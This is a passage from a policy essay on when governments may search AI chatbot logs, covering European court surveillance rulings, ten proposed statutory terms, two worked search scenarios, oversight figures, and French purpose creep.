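Several critics thought the court had conceded too much. Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021) objects that the judges examined procedures but accepted the surveillance itself, and never said whether all their criteria were compulsory. Only one of the 17 judges rejected bulk interception in principle, though three others wanted a judge to authorise it. ECHR Blog's *Guest Post on Big Brother Watch and Others v UK* (2021) criticises the court for not treating bulk surveillance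 as a harm in itself. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the court replaced fixed minimum standards with an overall assessment.

An agency searching chat logs could follow every procedure and still flag 10,000 harmless people, because the court's conditions do not include a measured error rate.

Neither standard was written for a provider that decides by itself to call the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for such referrals, including serious harm to life or physical safety, human review and a limit on what the provider hands over. The paper compares these criteria with 27 public documents from six US companies. Only OpenAI limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and that holds only if its safety notice is read as overriding its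 broader privacy policy.

### Ten terms for an access law

1. Permitted purposes. The law can list a few acts, such as making a biological weapon, or use a heading such as national security. A heading lets an agency react to new threats without waiting for the legislature, and the European court accepts broad grounds if the other safeguards are strong enough. A short list is better for chats because an approver can check a request against it.

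2. Approving body. An official inside the agency is the quickest choice and knows the subject, but may want the same results as the investigators. A judge is more independent, and in the US the text of chats will probably require one anyway. A specialist panel could tell whether a query about a virus would mostly catch vaccine researchers. The panel should examine the query and a judge should approve the release of names, with a short deadline for approval afterwards in emergencies.

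3. Scope of the query. A query can start from a known person or from a pattern of behaviour. Starting from a person exposes few strangers, while a pattern is the only way to find someone nobody suspects. Britain and the Netherlands told the European court that justifying every search term in advance would seriously restrict bulk interception, so it settled for categories. Searches of AI logs for a few catastrophic harms should be rare enough for the approver to see every query in full.

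4. Who runs the query. An agency that ran it could keep its sources secret and combine logs from several companies. If the provider runs it, other people's chats stay where they are and the company can challenge a strange request. The provider should run it, using sealed hardware if the query itself is secret.

5. Retention. Long retention helps investigators reconstruct a project that took months, but leaves more for thieves or a later government to find. The OECD's formula sets no limit of its own. Agencies should delete the chats they dismiss within about 30 days, and providers should keep logs no longer than their own safety work requires.

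6. Onward sharing. Plots cross borders, and de Mello Barreto points out that banned users move to other companies' models, which is a reason to warn other developers. But every recipient can reuse the data. The European court wants the law to state when transfers abroad may happen, and the recipient to store the data safely and restrict further disclosure. For other uses at home, Cheon and colleagues cite US rules that bar prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without consent or a court order. A similar rule for chats would sometimes protect a guilty person, but without it every search for a virus could become a search for tax fraud.

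7. Notice to users. Telling people about a search can expose a source or alert a suspect. The European court does not require notice if anyone who suspects interception can complain without proof. In practice, people seldom complain about searches they don't know about. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users once the danger has passed, and found that none of the six companies discloses whether it does so. Anyone whose chats an official opened should hear about it within a year, unless a judge extends the delay.

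8. Redress. A special tribunal can examine secret files, while an ordinary lawsuit can produce damages and a public ruling. The European court insists that a tribunal working without notice give reasons and be able to order deletion. The EU–US review court can do the latter, but it gives every complainant the same answer. A law that requires notice could offer both routes.

9. Payment. If searches cost an agency nothing, it has little reason to limit them. US law already generally makes agencies reimburse companies for the cost of producing stored communications. But a profitable fee would give a provider a reason to welcome searches. The government should pay the actual cost, publish the total and keep it separate from any contract to buy AI services.

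10. Expiry. A permanent law gives agencies certainty and avoids last-minute crises in the legislature, while an expiry date forces them to show results. Three years would allow time to collect evidence.

### A lead on a named group

Suppose an informant tells an agency that four people who have rented a small laboratory are asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The informant gives the agency three email addresses and a phone number but doesn't know which chatbot the group uses.

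Detecting attempts to make a biological weapon is on the list of permitted purposes. The agency writes down its evidence, and a judge approves a search of the past year's records at six providers for the four identifiers. Each provider checks its own records and reports only whether it has a match. Five find nothing, and the sixth finds three accounts.

An overseer at that provider reviews the matches before the agency receives any details. The phone number changed hands last spring and now belongs to a dance teacher, so the overseer removes her account. Another account belongs to a university department with 30 users, only one of whom is a suspect. The judge therefore approves releasing only that suspect's conversations and those from the third account.

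If the chats support the informant's story, the police can act that day. If the four turn out to be brewing beer, the agency deletes the text within 30 days and later tells the people whose chats it read. The overseer records the dance teacher as a false match.

The request satisfies all ten terms, but it hardly needs a new programme, because a judge could authorise most of it through warrants for named accounts. The programme's main benefit would be a fast way to ask several providers at once, which could still save lives if the group were close to succeeding.

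### A request for everyone who asked

In the other case, the agency has heard that somebody is trying to freeze-dry a dangerous bacterium. It has no suspect, so it asks a provider with 10 million accounts to name everyone who asked about freeze-drying bacteria in the past year. Suppose 20,000 accounts match, mostly belonging to vaccine researchers, microbiology students and people who make probiotics. If two of those accounts belong to people planning an attack, the average chance that an account on the list belongs to an attacker is 1 in 10,000.

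The purpose is permitted, and the request might satisfy much of the European court's test. The court considered reasonable suspicion less relevant to bulk interception, which aims mainly to prevent harm, so an independent body could approve "laboratory techniques" as a category of search term. But the request fails on scope, because the agency cannot explain why it suspects any particular account. In the US, a judge should refuse it for lack of probable cause. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Tracking of Online Search Queries and Histories* argues that even warrants covering everyone who searched for a keyword are unconstitutional, and proposes compulsory safeguards until legislatures outlaw such warrants.

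The agency would need to accept much tighter limits to make the request defensible. The provider would first run a test and report only the number of matches. If there were 20,000, the agency could limit the query to users who had also asked how to buy the equipment without leaving a record. Suppose this leaves 150 accounts, including one of the two attackers. Trained reviewers at the provider read the relevant conversations and keep six accounts, including the attacker's. The agency then asks a judge for the six names, each of which has, on average, about a 17% chance of being the attacker's.

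The law should also cap the number of names one query can produce, perhaps at 20, and require new approval before anyone repeats it. Even then, reviewers have read the chats of 149 harmless people, and the other attacker has escaped because he bought his equipment openly. The narrower request would still raise a constitutional problem in the US, because the provider would be searching on the government's orders.

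The agency would do better to warn providers about the technique and describe the warning signs, as the US nuclear agency did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Each provider could then decide whether to search its logs and, if Congress wrote an exception for biological threats, what to refer to the government. The agency could not compel a search under this option, but the government would receive far fewer names.

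### Figures an overseer should demand

Agencies and providers should report the same figures every six months, and the overseer should publish as many as possible.

| Figure | What to count | Result that should suspend searches |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | All of them, including tests, refusals and requests for an AI model to summarise chats | A way of searching that leaves no record |
| Accounts touched | Separate totals for accounts that software matched, people opened and the agency received | More names released than the cap allows |
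| True and false matches | People, not messages, with unresolved cases listed separately | Far fewer true matches than the agency predicted |
| Cases opened | Investigations that began or changed because of a log | A case opened for a purpose outside the list |
| Harms prevented | Plots in which the log gave police something they did not already have | None automatically, but a total of zero should weigh against renewal |
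| Breaches | Every breach, who found it and how long that took | A deliberate breach, or the same fault twice |

The three account totals prevent an agency from concealing a huge search by reporting only its small result. The report on the freeze-drying search would list 20,000 accounts matched in the test, 150 opened and six released.

An agency should also predict, before it starts, what share of the people it identifies will turn out to be dangerous. Suppose it predicts one in six. If investigators clear the first ten people, this could easily be bad luck, since it would happen about 16% of the time even if the prediction were right. If they clear the first 30, the chance falls to about 0.4% ((5/6)³⁰ ≈ 0.004), and the searches should stop until the agency can explain the result.

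These figures leave out the attackers the search missed. To estimate how many it misses, the overseer could set up test accounts that imitate a patient attacker, without telling the analysts, and count how many the search finds. After any real attack, the overseer should also check whether the attacker had an account that the search should have caught.

The number of harms prevented will be the hardest figure to trust. For each harm it claims to have prevented, the agency should have to show what it knew before the search and what it would probably have done without the log. Prevented catastrophes are rare, so a total of zero after one year proves very little. A total of zero after three years would be a reason to let the law expire, particularly if the false matches had continued.

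The agency should not control the suspension of its own access. Providers could require a digital key for every query, which an independent overseer would renew each month, so searches would stop if the overseer refused to renew it. During a suspension, police could still use warrants and emergency requests for people they already suspected.

### How purposes widen

France has extended a search power beyond its original purpose. Since 2015, French intelligence services have been allowed to run algorithms over communications data, such as who contacts whom and when, to detect terrorist threats. In July 2024, parliament extended the technique to foreign interference. A 2025 law against drug trafficking would have added organised crime. France's human rights commission objected to that extension and warned of a dangerous tendency to apply exceptional counterterrorism measures to other offences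 (CNCDH, 2025).

The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in June 2025. According to a French Sénat report, the problem was that it included web addresses. A full web address can reveal what somebody is reading, and a prompt usually reveals more. In 2026 the government tried again with an article in a new bill, which an Assemblée nationale committee record describes as a response to the ruling.

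There were serious reasons for extending the technique beyond terrorism, since drug gangs also kill people. The *Rapport d'activité 2023* of the CNCTR, the body that supervises French surveillance, shows that organised crime had become the leading reason for surveillance, measured by the number of people watched. Officials whose largest problem is not terrorism will think it wasteful to limit a technique to terrorism.

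France widened the power through public votes, and a court blocked part of the change. Requiring the legislature to vote on each new purpose is therefore a useful but weak rule. Parliament also voted with little evidence. The government was due to give Parliament a report on the technique by July 2024, the month of the first extension, and deputies complained in a later Assemblée nationale amendment that the report had still not arrived.

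A law on AI logs should bar the legislature from adding a purpose for access until the overseer has published results for the existing ones. Each new purpose should also have its own expiry date. A later legislature could repeal these conditions, but it would have to do so openly.

### A government hostile to its critics

A government can watch its critics under a permitted purpose by describing a protest at a pipeline as a planned attack on infrastructure, then searching for everyone who helped to organise it. OECD members promised not to seek data in order to suppress criticism or dissent, but an agency states its own purpose. They also promised not to disadvantage people "solely" because of characteristics such as religion or political affiliation, so an agency could evade that rule by giving one additional reason.

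Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, warns that AI removes a practical limit on such abuse, because a government no longer needs enough analysts to read everything it collects. The article cites a New York Times account of how talks between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense collapsed after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans. A company's refusal can help, but the company may change its mind, or the government may find a more willing supplier.

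Some of the ten terms would make it harder to search logs for political purposes unnoticed. The list of purposes should describe physical acts and avoid words such as "extremism". Requests about journalists, politicians or campaigners should need a judge's approval, even when the agency wants only account details. Because a US president can dismiss some supposedly independent officials, at least one overseer should work for someone other than the president, as in the SWIFT programme.

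A government with a compliant legislature could repeal all of these terms. But it could not recover conversations that providers had already deleted, so short retention would protect people even after a repeal. It would also have to build any search system that did not already exist, which would take time and might attract attention. A democracy should therefore be slow to build a system that can search everyone's chats by subject, which a later government could use to find everyone who shares an opinion. A system that only looks up named accounts would be much less useful for that.
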